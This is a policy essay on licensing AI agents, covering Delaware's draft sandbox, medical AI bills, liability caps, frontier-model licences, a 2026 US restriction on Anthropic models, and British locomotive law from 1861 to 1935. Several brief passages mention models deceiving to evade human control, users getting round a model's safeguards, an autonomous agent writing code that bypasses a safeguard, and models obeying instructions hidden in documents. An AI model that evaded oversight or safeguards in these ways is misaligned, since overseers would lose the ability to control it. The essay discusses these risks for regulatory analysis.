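James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October 2026 to ask for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026), an AI-written summary of an Ars Technica article, reports that Comer fears the new form would help owners escape responsibility for reckless AI, and that opaque interests may be seeking to capture regulation and keep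 competitors out. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points to a more specific conflict of interest, since an official who would run the scheme publicly argued for it alongside the founder of the firm building it. The state also has a financial interest, because taxes and fees on companies bring in about a third of its revenue. Spotlight Delaware quotes Patibanda-Sanchez as saying that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit".

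Secrecy is a more serious weakness. Records that participants submit would be exempt from Delaware's public-records law. The committee would have to publish a final report, but interim reports would be optional. Advocates of permission by default argue that society learns from experience, but most of the experience from the sandbox would reach only officials and the companies themselves. Nobody had introduced the draft in the legislature as of 19 November, so it may change.

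### Whether the professions keep AI out

Advocates of permission by default make two charges of protectionism, which need different evidence. One is that doctors, nurses and therapists use licensing to keep AI out of their work. The other is that the first AI firms to get licences will use them to keep out later entrants.

The professions are trying to restrict AI. The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979, whose July 2026 version banned using AI to direct unlicensed staff in clinical work that requires a licence, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The board, which licenses therapists, supported the bill. The bill became law on 30 September, according to the legislative tracker GovBuddy. Associations of psychologists and family therapists sponsored another California bill, SB 903, on AI in psychotherapy, according to a second *Bill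 Analysis* (2026) by the board. In Illinois, only licensed professionals may offer therapy, according to the National Law Review. A resolution submitted to the American Medical Association (2026) in March proposed model legislation to stop AI "providers" from getting independent licences. The AMA's later framework would license an AI system for a defined clinical task but not to practise medicine. Utah's medical board also objected to that state's pilot.

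The other side is organised too. A member of ALEC, a group that circulates model legislation to state politicians, submitted a version of the Cicero bill, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, as a draft ALEC policy. M. Aguilar's report in the health-news outlet STAT on 14 October 2026, *Lobbyists and trade groups fight to shape how states regulate medical AI*, covers the wider contest, which involves the AMA. Citing that report, Nonalgorithmic says lobbyists are already organising campaigns across several states, and expects more bills on AI licences and sandboxes in 2027.

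None of this proves a selfish motive, because a nurse who sincerely believed that AI would hurt patients would support the same bill as one worried about wages. Looking at what happened when professions restricted rivals in the past is more useful.

The closest evidence concerns nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training, whom the Cicero Institute cites as a precedent. In *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (2016), Morris Kleiner, Allison Marier and colleagues compared American states as they changed what these nurses could do without a doctor. Using insurance claims, they found that tighter rules raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3% to 16%. Doctors' wages rose and nurse practitioners' wages fell, as one would expect if the rules protected doctors. They found no sign that the tighter rules reduced infant deaths or malpractice premiums.

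The price effect is convincing, but the finding on quality is less so. Very few infants die because of a poor check-up, so the rules could have changed the quality of care without noticeably changing the death rate.

Other research mostly supports this. A White House review, *Occupational Licensing* (2015), found higher prices under stricter licensing in 9 of 11 studies and better quality in only 2 of 12. Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and colleagues studied an online market for home improvements in *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2020). Customers cared much more about prices and reviews than about whether a tradesman had a licence, and where licensing was stricter, prices were higher but customers were no more satisfied. Reviews would protect patients less well than homeowners, though, since few people can tell from a consultation whether the diagnosis was right.

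Early midwife licensing is an important exception. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), Mark Anderson, Ryan Brown and colleagues compared American states and cities that began licensing midwives at different dates between 1900 and 1940. They found that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by about 7%. Many midwives at the time had little formal training, so a basic requirement could remove some dangerous practice. The nurse practitioners in the later study were already well trained, so extra supervision had much less to add.

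Autonomous AI is probably more like the midwives of 1900 than the nurse practitioners, because there is no accepted standard yet for telling good systems from bad. The research therefore supports a basic test for AI and gives good reason to distrust restrictions that continue after a system has passed it. Some of the new laws are suspect for that reason. Since April 2026 Delaware has barred any nonhuman entity from holding a licence as a nurse, physician or physician assistant, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Unlike a staged licence, a flat ban does not loosen as the evidence improves.

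The effect on prices is also likely to be larger than in these studies, because keeping out one AI system could remove millions of cheap consultations from the market, rather than one nurse practitioner's working hours.

### Whether the first AI firms keep later ones out

The cost of a licence alone can protect early AI firms. If the evidence for a licence costs $3 million, a firm with 1,000,000 patients pays $3 per patient, while a newcomer with 50,000 pays $60. The early firm also has a long record, and it may lobby for a test that suits its product. People have long suspected established firms of shaping such rules. Critics of Britain's 1865 law on road locomotives, for example, say that railway interests were behind it.

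Financial sandboxes provide the nearest direct evidence. In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr and colleagues studied the sandbox that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened in 2016. Firms that entered raised about 15% more capital afterwards, and their chance of raising any rose by about half. The results were similar whether the researchers compared early entrants with later ones or compared entrants with similar firms that never joined. Admission seems to have helped partly by reassuring investors who knew little about the firms.

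The FCA accepted 50 of the 146 applications to the first two rounds of its sandbox (*Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*, 2017). If investors treat admission as a sign of quality, they may treat rejection as a bad sign, even though some of the rejected firms will be good.

But most of the firms that entered the sandbox were start-ups competing mainly with established banks, so it helped new firms against old ones as well as the chosen start-ups against the rest. These studies also don't follow the admitted firms for long enough, or in the right way, to show whether those firms later kept others out. The claim that early AI licensees would do so is therefore plausible but largely untested.

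Whether licensing protects incumbents depends more on the details of each scheme than on licensing itself. The Cicero bill is fairly favourable to latecomers. It has published benchmarks, firm deadlines and a cheap route through ethics review, and it does not limit the number of licences. A company with a full licence in one state could usually skip the provisional stage in another, which would help successful early firms expand but would also spare newcomers from repeating the same trial. Delaware's draft is more worrying because a rival that the committee rejects could not appeal, or use public-records law to see what the successful applicants had told the committee.

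### Where liability fails

The Cicero bill's own terms also favour AI companies. It includes a finding that regulation should not protect the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions, but Nonalgorithmic replies that the bill's damages cap, two-thirds rule and insurance mandates "plainly serve the economic interests of AI companies". In a January memo, the Cicero Institute (2026) promised legal certainty for investors and open "white spaces" for start-ups. Shorter waits would benefit both companies and patients, but the damages cap saves companies money by reducing what they pay the patients they injure.

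Shavell's other two considerations, whether injured people will sue and whether the firm can pay, weigh against permission by default as a whole. If an agent overcharges a million customers by $5 each, it takes $5 million, but hardly anyone will sue over $5. A public prosecutor or a group lawsuit can sometimes recover the money, but only if somebody notices the pattern. In medicine, the problem is usually proof. If one injured patient in ten discovers the cause and sues successfully, the company pays for about a tenth of the harm, and its incentive to prevent the harm falls proportionally.

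To make proof easier, the Cicero bill requires companies to keep a record of every version of their AI for two years, so that inspectors can replay a decision. Version 2.0 of the bill exempts components that the company cannot access, such as general-purpose language models. The record would therefore leave out such a model even if it had made the diagnosis.

Liability also works only if there is enough money to pay claims. The bill suggests malpractice cover of $1 million per incident and $3 million in total, plus a bond of at least $50,000. Suppose a bad update leads an AI to prescribe the wrong dose to 50 patients, each with losses of $500,000. The insurance would pay at most 12% of the $25 million total. The bill does require cover to reflect the number of patients, so a state could demand much more. But insurers manage risk by pooling independent mistakes, and doctors in different towns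 rarely make the same mistake on the same day. One update can cause the same mistake in every town at once, which makes high limits expensive and perhaps impossible to buy.

Money cannot reverse some losses, so insurance cannot fully make up for them. If an AI system misses a cancer and the patient dies, a large payment will help the family, and the fear of having to pay it may make the company more careful beforehand. But if the company is careless anyway, the lawsuit comes too late for the patient. Limiting the number of patients at first could prevent some of these deaths, if supervisors find the system's fault in time.

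The invoice agent is almost the opposite. Its mistakes cost money, which a court can order the maker to repay. The customer has a contract with the maker and will probably notice a missing payment within weeks. A £500 limit keeps each loss small, and a sensible customer could demand that limit without a regulator's help. As long as the maker is insured against many customers losing money at once, a compulsory licence would add a lot of cost and little safety.

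## The case that domain licences permit too much

A payments regulator would check whether the invoice agent pays the right people. The model inside the agent may also be able to find security holes in a bank's software or help somebody design a pathogen, but the regulator would have no reason to test for either. Some critics of domain licences therefore want to regulate the model, or the company that develops it. Others think people should keep making certain decisions themselves, however good the machine's record becomes.

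### Risks that belong to no domain

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an early case for licensing the most capable general-purpose models in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They define a frontier model as a highly capable model that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose a severe risk to public safety. Their examples of such abilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and using deception to evade human control. They see value in sector-specific rules but expect them to miss some of the gravest risks.

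One reason is that nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Overall performance improves fairly smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills can appear suddenly. Users keep finding new ones after release, and new tools can add more. A record of a million correct payments is almost no help in predicting these skills.

Another objection is that a domain licence binds only those who apply for one. A hospital will apply because it has a reputation to protect and a regulator that can close it, but a terrorist will not. A supervised trial of AI in hospitals therefore does nothing to stop somebody from using the same model to make a poison. The developer can build in safeguards, but users keep finding ways round them, and once a model leaks the developer loses control of it. After Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023,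 people posted copies on several websites within a week.

Anderljung and colleagues would consider requiring a government licence to release a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop one. The release licence would resemble drug approval, in that the developer would have to show that it had met set safety standards. The development licence would apply earlier, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies often use new models internally first. It might require good security and a risk assessment before training starts. They compare the development licence to the special certificate that experimental aircraft need in the United States even for test flights.

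Either licence could cover the activity or the company. If it covered the activity, officials would have to judge each new model. If it covered the company, they could judge the company's security and procedures once and then inspect it, as they do with banks. This would be quicker but would rely more on the company's own judgement of each model.

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) said that licensing the models of the day might be excessive, and warned that regulation can strengthen incumbents. Some of its authors worked for such firms, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

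Somebody also has to decide which models need a licence. A popular test is the amount of computing power used in training, because developers know it in advance. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* describes it as a screen, "not a definition of risk", since developers can stay just under the threshold or improve a model cheaply after training. A threshold is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to test, but it is a poor measure of whether they are dangerous.

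### The American position in 2026

The United States has no law requiring a licence for frontier models, but in June 2026 its government began to directly influence which of them the public could use.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered, with help from classified tests of their cybersecurity abilities. Developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence. It is also much narrower than what Anderljung and colleagues had in mind, because it would not cover a model that was very good at designing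 pathogens but poor at hacking.

The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, saw the order as broadly continuing a voluntary approach. A commentary in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the courts would immediately block any compulsory permit not authorised by statute.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to deny all foreign nationals access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both for every customer, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that somebody had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards, but said the method had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The company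 had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, withdrawing its models while comparable ones stayed available did little for security.

The letter imposed a licence requirement under Commerce's power to notify a company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why this power may not cover access to Fable. The rule for foreigners inside the United States covers the release of technology, and a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its code or weights. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training another model on enough of its answers. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

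OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June. At the government's request, it limited the first release to a small group of partners, and it got official agreement to a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner's analysis for the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although no single one does. Conner used the same label in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article for the legal site Lawfare.

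The Center is a liberal think tank and a critic of the administration, but the label fits Anthropic's case well. OpenAI's case is weaker evidence because the company agreed to a request, but it had just seen a rival lose its best products and had little reason to risk refusing.

The Trump administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. As of mid-October, outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether a developer could share a covered model with a foreign government. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, has sued for information, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

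This is far from the published standards and expert regulators that Anderljung and colleagues wanted. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June action "the worst version" of a licensing regime, because it was arbitrary and came after release. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair law. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and review by the courts. The dispute is therefore more about the terms of such a power than about whether the government should have it. The maker of the invoice agent would at least know in advance which error rate would lose it its licence. Anthropic had no such standard to go by before its letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon.

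### What a model licence leaves open

Even a well-designed model licence could not show that a system is fit to prescribe drugs or drive a car. Anderljung and colleagues concede that the harmfulness of what a model does "may depend almost entirely on context that is not visible during model development". They give the example of copywriting, which is useful to a company but harmful when used by a propagandist. Similarly, a model might prescribe safely when it has a patient's full record but dangerously when it has only what the patient remembers to mention.

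If a model passes every test for weapons, hacking and deception, the regulator has good reason to think it will not help destroy a city. But the regulator still doesn't know whether the model will detect that two of a patient's drugs interact, so someone has to test that separately in a clinic.

Withdrawing a model licence also stops every use of the model, even when the problem is confined to one domain. When Anthropic disabled Fable, people who used it for translation or bookkeeping lost it along with anyone who might have used it for hacking. That may be right if the danger is a cyberattack on a power grid, but it would be out of proportion if the problem were a few invoices paid incorrectly.

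### A limit that no record can lift

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, object to the last step on the ladder, full autonomy. The four, who work at the AI model-hosting company Hugging Face, rate agents by how much control the model has over what a program does. At the lowest level, the model only produces text. At higher levels, it chooses which tool to use, and then which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, full autonomy, it writes and runs new code beyond the limits its developers set. Mitchell and her colleagues see no clear benefit in full autonomy and would not allow it even in an AI with general human-level abilities.

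Two of their arguments apply directly to track records. The first is that actions that look safe one at a time can combine in harmful ways, and an agent that writes its own code may create a process that gets round a safeguard. The agent's record cannot cover code it has not yet written. The second is that people are more likely to misplace their trust in a system that is usually right. On this view, a good record is itself a risk because it makes supervisors less watchful.

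The paper is more compatible with domain licences than its title suggests. Even at its third stage, when no clerk sees most of the payments, the invoice agent would not be fully autonomous in this sense, because people decide which functions it has and none of those functions lets it write new software. A regulator could adopt the paper's rule as a fixed limit and still promote systems below it.

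Their line is hard to draw, though. Many programmers now use agents that write and run code all day, usually inside a restricted environment. If those restrictions count as limits set by developers, the agents are not fully autonomous and the rule permits a great deal, but if writing and running code is enough to make an agent fully autonomous, the rule bans a tool already in common use.

The paper ends with a false alarm from 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake. This is a good argument for independent checks, but a weaker one for relying on an approver who sees only what the machine shows, because someone looking only at the faulty screen would have had nothing to compare it with.

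### Why doctors want to keep the decision

The AMA took a similar position on medicine in 2026. At its annual meeting in June, delegates adopted policies that AI should assist doctors and never make decisions autonomously, according to the AMA. Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) reported the policies on 10 June. The delegates also opposed using AI in place of a physician's review when an insurer decides whether to pay for care. One resolution commits the AMA to seek laws requiring that AI tools "be used at the direction of the treating physician", according to *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026). In November the AMA announced further policy in *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*.

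The position is slightly less absolute than that title. The June resolution also ordered a study of how regulators might license autonomous AI, and the AMA's October framework would let an agent earn authority over particular tasks. The usual reasons for human control lead to different rules, so much depends on which one the delegates care about most.

The most common argument concerns accountability. A patient harmed by an AI needs somebody to answer for it, but that person doesn't have to be the one who made the decision. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) reprints older AMA policy requiring developers of autonomous clinical systems to accept liability for their failures and carry insurance. A developer cannot sit down with a patient and take personal responsibility, as a good doctor can, and no medical board can strike it off. Still, the need for accountability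 mainly supports a rule about who answers for mistakes, and a domain licence can include that rule.

The loss of human skill is a better reason for caution. The same AMA policy says a qualified human should generally be able to override an AI's medical decisions. It defines a qualified human as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. After AI has done the work for ten years, fewer doctors may meet that definition.

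There is some evidence that doctors can lose skill soon after they start using AI. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). Before the clinics introduced an AI that highlights growths in the bowel, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, the figure was 22.4% in procedures done without the AI. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so a change in the patients or the workload might explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, keeping doctors in charge of every procedure, as these clinics did, does not preserve the skill, and a regulator that wants to preserve it should require regular practice without the AI.

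The remaining reason is that a human decision may be valuable in itself. Somebody who faces a prison sentence, or whose mother is on life support, may feel entitled to a decision by a person who can understand what it means, however few errors the software makes. European data-protection law partly reflects this idea by giving people a qualified right not to face solely automated decisions that seriously affect them. That right does not depend on how accurate the software is.

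This is the only one of these reasons that would hold regardless of the AI's record, but it applies to fairly few decisions. Hardly anyone wants a human to pay an invoice for its own sake. Patients also disagree, and one who faces a four-month wait for a doctor may prefer the machine. A right to ask for a person would respect both preferences better than a ban. The older AMA policy supports a form of this right, a clinician's review on request.

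### Whether a human approver adds safety

Many people would keep a human in the loop simply because two checks seem safer than one. The evidence for this is poor. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people, AI systems and the two together did the same task. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. That shortfall was small but real, at 0.23 standard deviations.

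The average combines two different patterns. When people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. People who are good at a task are probably better at judging when to overrule the AI.

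This weakens the case for a permanent approver, because a system that has earned promotion is likely to be better than the person checking it. The experiments ran between 2020 and 2023, and AI has improved a lot since, so the hotel-review pattern is probably more common now. But most of the experiments measured average accuracy, so they provide little evidence about whether a supervisor would stop a rare disaster. Few of them involved anything like a clerk approving an agent's actions.

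A careful reviewer can introduce more errors than they fix. Suppose an AI gets 50 cases in 10,000 wrong, and the reviewer corrects 30 of them but spoils 1% of the 9,950 that were right. That leaves about 120 wrong decisions instead of 50. But the two kinds of mistake may not be equally bad. If the reviewer can only delay payments, and delaying a good payment does a tenth of the harm of sending a bad one, the total harm falls by about 40%.

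A human check is therefore most useful when the reviewer has information the AI lacks, or when the reviewer's only power is to pause an action that would be hard to undo. A licence that only requires a person to sign off on every case doesn't guarantee either condition.

### One system under both kinds of licence

Model licences and domain licences compete for money and for the few officials who understand AI, and a government that has one may think it does not need the other. In principle the two work well together, because they deal with different risks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that identical standards for very different agents would create needless barriers for some and dangerous gaps for others. A regulator could require a model licence only for the most capable models, a domain licence only where mistakes do serious harm, and a human decision only where people have good reason to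 insist on one.

In a hypothetical example, an American health insurer wants an agent built on a frontier model to handle its claims. A national regulator tests the model for dangerous abilities and licenses its release. The state insurance regulator then lets the agent pay claims of up to $500 without approval. By law, only a physician may refuse a claim on medical grounds, and the physician must reach a view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Paying claims needs no such rule, because a patient whose claim is paid has nothing to appeal.

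| What happens | Model regulator | Insurance regulator | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays 50,000 small claims accurately | Does nothing | May raise the limit to $5,000 | Physicians still decide them |
| The agent pays the same claims twice | Does nothing, unless the fault lies in the model | Requires a clerk to approve every payment again | Physicians still decide them |
| Testers find that the model can break into banks | Restricts or suspends the model everywhere | Moves the agent to an older licensed model, with the limit that model had earned | Physicians still decide them |
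| The developer brings out a new model | Tests it before release | Repeats part of the first stage | Physicians still decide them |
| The insurer asks to let the agent refuse claims | Has no say | Cannot permit it | Only the legislature can change the rule |

The situation in the third row requires planning ahead. The restrictions on Fable lasted 18 days, and an insurer that relied entirely on such a model could have left its customers' bills unpaid throughout that time. The domain licence should therefore require a substitute, either an older model or enough staff to do the work by hand.

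Combining model licences with domain licences need not double the cost. If 40 firms build agents on the same model, the model regulator can test once whether it obeys instructions hidden in a document, and the firms can concentrate on their own domains. A firm that uses a small, weak model would need no model licence. But the regulators would have to tell each other about faults they find. If the insurance regulator traced the double payments to the model, banks and hospitals that ran the same model would need to know that day, and under separate domain licences nobody would be responsible for telling them.

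## British road law from 1861 to the driving test

Britain let motor vehicles onto its roads in a way that only loosely resembles a learner driver's progress to a full licence, the usual model for staged licensing. Parliament allowed road engines 10 miles an hour in 1861, cut this to 4 in 1865, and exempted light cars from the lower limit only in 1896. New drivers did not have to pass a test until 1935. None of these laws set out in advance what record would justify a wider permission.

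### Steam engines and farmers

The vehicles of 1861 were mostly traction engines, heavy steam machines that hauled loads or took ploughing gear from farm to farm. Their makers and the farmers who used them wanted settled tolls and a clear right to use the roads. In *The Birth of the British Motor Car* (1982), the historian T. R. Nicholson treats the first Act as the outcome of bargaining among the groups involved.

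The *Locomotive Act 1861* limited locomotives to 10 miles an hour on the open road and 5 in any city, town or village. Each locomotive needed a crew of two and normally could not be wider than 7 feet or heavier than 12 tons. The Home Secretary could restrict locomotives in any district where local authorities reported a danger.

That last power mattered more than the speed limit. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, the Earl of Hardwicke told the Lords in 1865 that local authorities had appealed to the Home Secretary so often that the use of engines had almost entirely stopped. Hansard reports that the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, had told the Commons that April he had never banned engines anywhere, but had confined them to the night in several districts, generally from 10 or 11 in the evening until 6 or 7 in the morning. For a farmer, this may have amounted to a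 ban. Lord Kinnaird, who had two engines and farms five miles apart, said he would have to give up the engines if he could move them only at night.

The Locomotives Act 1865 was therefore partly a relief measure. It abolished the Home Secretary's power, left control to local authorities, raised the maximum size to 9 feet and 14 tons, and allowed engines to run for more hours in many districts. But it tightened the rules on speed and crew. Engines had to keep to 4 miles an hour, or 2 in towns, with a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Anybody with a horse could stop the engine by raising a hand, as the passages of the Act in Mental Floss' *Ridiculous U.K. Traffic Laws of Yore* show.

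This may have been a fair exchange for a slow engine with a heavy load, but it was a very bad one for anything faster. A 20-mile journey on open road that had taken two people two hours now took three people five hours, which raised the total labour from four hours to fifteen.

The *Highways and Locomotives (Amendment) Act 1878* eased the rules slightly. It dropped the flag requirement in England and let the person walking ahead of an engine stay closer to it, at 20 yards, but kept the speed limits. It also let counties close their roads to engines for up to eight consecutive hours a day and charge up to £10 a year for a licence, though engines used solely for farming were exempt from the fee.

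### How light cars came under the same rules

The Act of 1861 applied to every locomotive "propelled by Steam or any other than Animal Power", and the Act of 1865 repeated the phrase. The wording covered petrol and electric cars, though nobody in 1861 was thinking of them. In 1881 the High Court held that even a steam tricycle was a locomotive. According to Hansard, Lord Harris, who introduced the government's reform bill in 1896, told the Lords that the courts had extended the definition to any vehicle not moved by a man's legs or a horse's.

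John Henry Knight, an inventor from Farnham in Surrey, built a petrol car in 1895 that weighed a little under 5 hundredweight and produced about one horsepower. The law applied the same rules to it as to a traction engine, which could legally weigh 56 times as much. Magistrates fined both Knight and the assistant who was driving. *The Autocar 1896/05/30*, on Grace's Guide, records that a London magistrate fined Walter Bersey 40 shillings in May 1896 for driving an electric carriage on the highway.

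A modern regulator could easily make the same mistake by writing a rule for "any AI agent" with the largest systems in mind. Broad wording stops people from escaping the rule with a slightly different machine, but somebody then has to notice when the rule covers a machine for which the restrictions make no sense. With the road laws, Parliament took until 1896 to act.

Local authorities could set their own speed limits of up to 2 miles an hour, according to vLex's *Cooper v Hawkins* (1904). Owners had to pay the £10 fee in each county that charged it, so one who worked across three counties could owe £30 a year. Permitted hours could also clash. If one county closed its roads from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. and its neighbour from 4 p.m. to midnight, an engine that reached the boundary at 4 p.m. would have to wait eight hours.

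Some counties also kept the red flag after 1878, although Nicholson thinks they exceeded their powers. West Sussex wanted a second flag behind the vehicle. Worcester People and Places' *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (2023) describes how Henry Hewetson, the English agent for Benz engines, mocked a flag rule by giving his young son a pencil with a one-inch red ribbon as the flag.

Even ministers were unsure what the law was. In 1896 Lord Harris described a man with a flag 40 yards ahead of the vehicle, a distance found in none of the Acts. Henry Chaplin, the minister in charge of the bill, gave the right distance but described the man as waving a red flag, which Parliament had stopped requiring in England 18 years earlier.

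### Twelve or fourteen miles an hour

The Locomotives on Highways Act 1896 exempted vehicles under three tons from the earlier Acts, provided they gave off no visible smoke and pulled no more than one other vehicle. Secondary accounts give the new speed limit as either 12 or 14 miles an hour. Both figures are genuine, and *The Motor Laws as They Exist*, in the early motoring handbook *Motors and Motor-Driving*, prints the two texts that explain them.

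Section 4 of the Act set a maximum speed of 14 miles an hour and allowed the Local Government Board, the department responsible for local authorities, to prescribe a lower one. The Board's Order of 9 November 1896 set a limit of 12 miles an hour for most cars, 8 for those between one and a half and two tons, and 5 for anything heavier. A vehicle towing another could go no faster than 6. The Order took effect on 14 November, the same day as the Act, so driving at 14 miles an hour was never legal under the new law.

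One supporter of a fixed speed limit complained that policemen judged "furious driving" by how hard the horse was working, a test that could not be used for cars. The figures themselves came mostly from bargaining. Some members of the Commons wanted 14 miles an hour, while others and the Central Chamber of Agriculture wanted 10. According to Hansard, Michael Flavin, an Irish member, proposed splitting the difference. The Commons kept 14 as the ceiling, but the Board's limit of 12 was exactly halfway between the two proposals. The weight limit had a similar history, starting at two tons, rising to four in the Lords, and ending at three.

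The Order contains something close to a stage. Its speed limits were to last for six months "and thereafter until we otherwise direct", so the end of the six months was an obvious time for the Board to review how the cars had performed. But the Board did not promise a review or say what results would justify a higher limit. The handbook still listed the limit of 12 miles an hour among the existing regulations, alongside petrol rules issued in 1900.

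### From licences to a driving test

The Motor Car Act 1903 raised the speed limit to 20 miles an hour and required every car to carry a registration number. Drivers needed a licence for the first time, which the council issued without a test to anyone aged 17 or over for five shillings. Every new licence gave full driving rights, so the law had no rule for extending them, but a court could suspend the licence after a driving offence.

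The Act was supposed to last three years. In 1906, a majority of a Royal Commission recommended that Parliament abolish the speed limit. Parliament instead renewed the whole Act year after year until the Road Traffic Act 1930 replaced it. The 1930 Act removed the general speed limit for cars and required drivers to insure against injuring other people. The Road Traffic Act 1934 introduced a driving test and a speed limit of 30 miles an hour in built-up areas.

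The test became compulsory in June 1935 for people who had first taken out a licence on or after 1 April 1934. Learners had to display L-plates and drive with an experienced driver beside them. Supporters of staged AI licences have this arrangement in mind, though it had only two stages. Anyone who passed could immediately drive alone at night in the rain, which modern graduated schemes try to prevent. People who had been driving before April 1934 never had to take the test, regardless of their skill.

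| Law | Vehicles | Speed limit (mph) | People | Places and hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1861 | Any not moved by animals, normally up to 12 tons | 10; 5 in towns | Crew of two | Home Secretary could restrict engines by district |
| 1865 | The same, normally up to 14 tons | 4; 2 in towns | Crew of three, one 60 yards ahead with a flag | Local authorities could make regulations |
| 1878 (England) | The same | 4; 2 in towns | Crew of three, one 20 yards ahead | Counties could close roads for eight hours a day, and unsafe bridges altogether |
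| 1896 | Under 3 tons | 12; less if heavy or towing | One competent person | Councils could close weak bridges |
| 1903 | Registered motor cars | 20 | Licensed driver, no test | Lower limits after a local inquiry |
| 1930 | Cars | None in general | Licensed and insured driver | Orders for particular roads |
| 1934 | Cars | 30 in built-up areas | New drivers must pass a test | The speed limit itself depends on the place |

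Only some of these limits resemble a domain as a staged licence would define it. Limits on place and hours, such as Grey's night-time orders and the closure of weak bridges, come closest. Speed is also a condition of use, and an engineer would include it in an automated car's operational design domain. The crew requirement is closer to the other half of a licence, the degree of autonomy, because the man in front was there to stop the engine when the driver could not see the danger. Weight determined which machines the rules covered, and a record of safe operation could not move a vehicle out of its weight class.

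The clearest domain permission of the period was a minor one, but it was more exact than any for ordinary motoring. *Light Locomotives (Ireland)* (1903) allowed a county council to open named roads to motor racing on specified days, up to three a year. The council could decline to grant permission again.

Heavy engines were still tightly restricted in 1916, when Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives Article IL* reminded employers that a locomotive could not exceed 4 miles an hour, or 2 in towns. A 1904 order had raised the weight limit for motor cars from three tons to five, according to Commercial Motor's *The Law of Heavy Motorcars I*. The law had loosened by moving more vehicles into the less restricted class, while the rules for the rest had eased little despite half a century of experience.

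### Whether evidence of safety changed the law

In 1865 members of Parliament argued mainly from anecdote. Grey mentioned fatal accidents but didn't say how many. The Earl of Caithness had driven an engine 160 miles from Inverness to John o'Groats and claimed not to have frightened a single horse. Wykeham Martin had better evidence, a certificate from the municipal authorities that engines had worked in the narrow streets of Rochester and Chatham for seven years without an accident. But he didn't say how many journeys they had made, and the House required a crew of three in Rochester as it did everywhere else.

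The Commons voted by 90 to 32 that the flagman should walk no more than 60 yards ahead, because the driver might otherwise lose sight of him, and then by 73 to 35 to keep the limit at 60 yards rather than 100. The Earl of Carnarvon objected in the Lords that the man could then walk 5 yards ahead and be useless. The final Act made 60 yards the minimum distance instead of the maximum.

The change of 1878 had a better basis. In 1873, even witnesses who opposed the engines admitted to a select committee that horses soon got used to them. According to Hansard, Colonel Chaplin told the Commons in 1877 that some evidence suggested the red flag itself frightened horses. Another member replied that 12 of the 15 witnesses had an interest in making or promoting engines. That is a fair objection to the testimony on horses in general, but less so to the admissions, which came from opponents of the engines.

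In 1896 Britain had no experience of light cars, largely because the old law kept them off the road. Lord Harris conceded that his department had therefore drafted the bill "in the dark". He hoped that legal use would "by degrees produce that experience", which is very close to the argument for a supervised first stage. Hansard records that in the Commons, Henry Hobhouse wanted a lower weight limit so that experiments could begin on a small scale. Nobody proposed counting accidents per mile or setting the result that would justify the next step.

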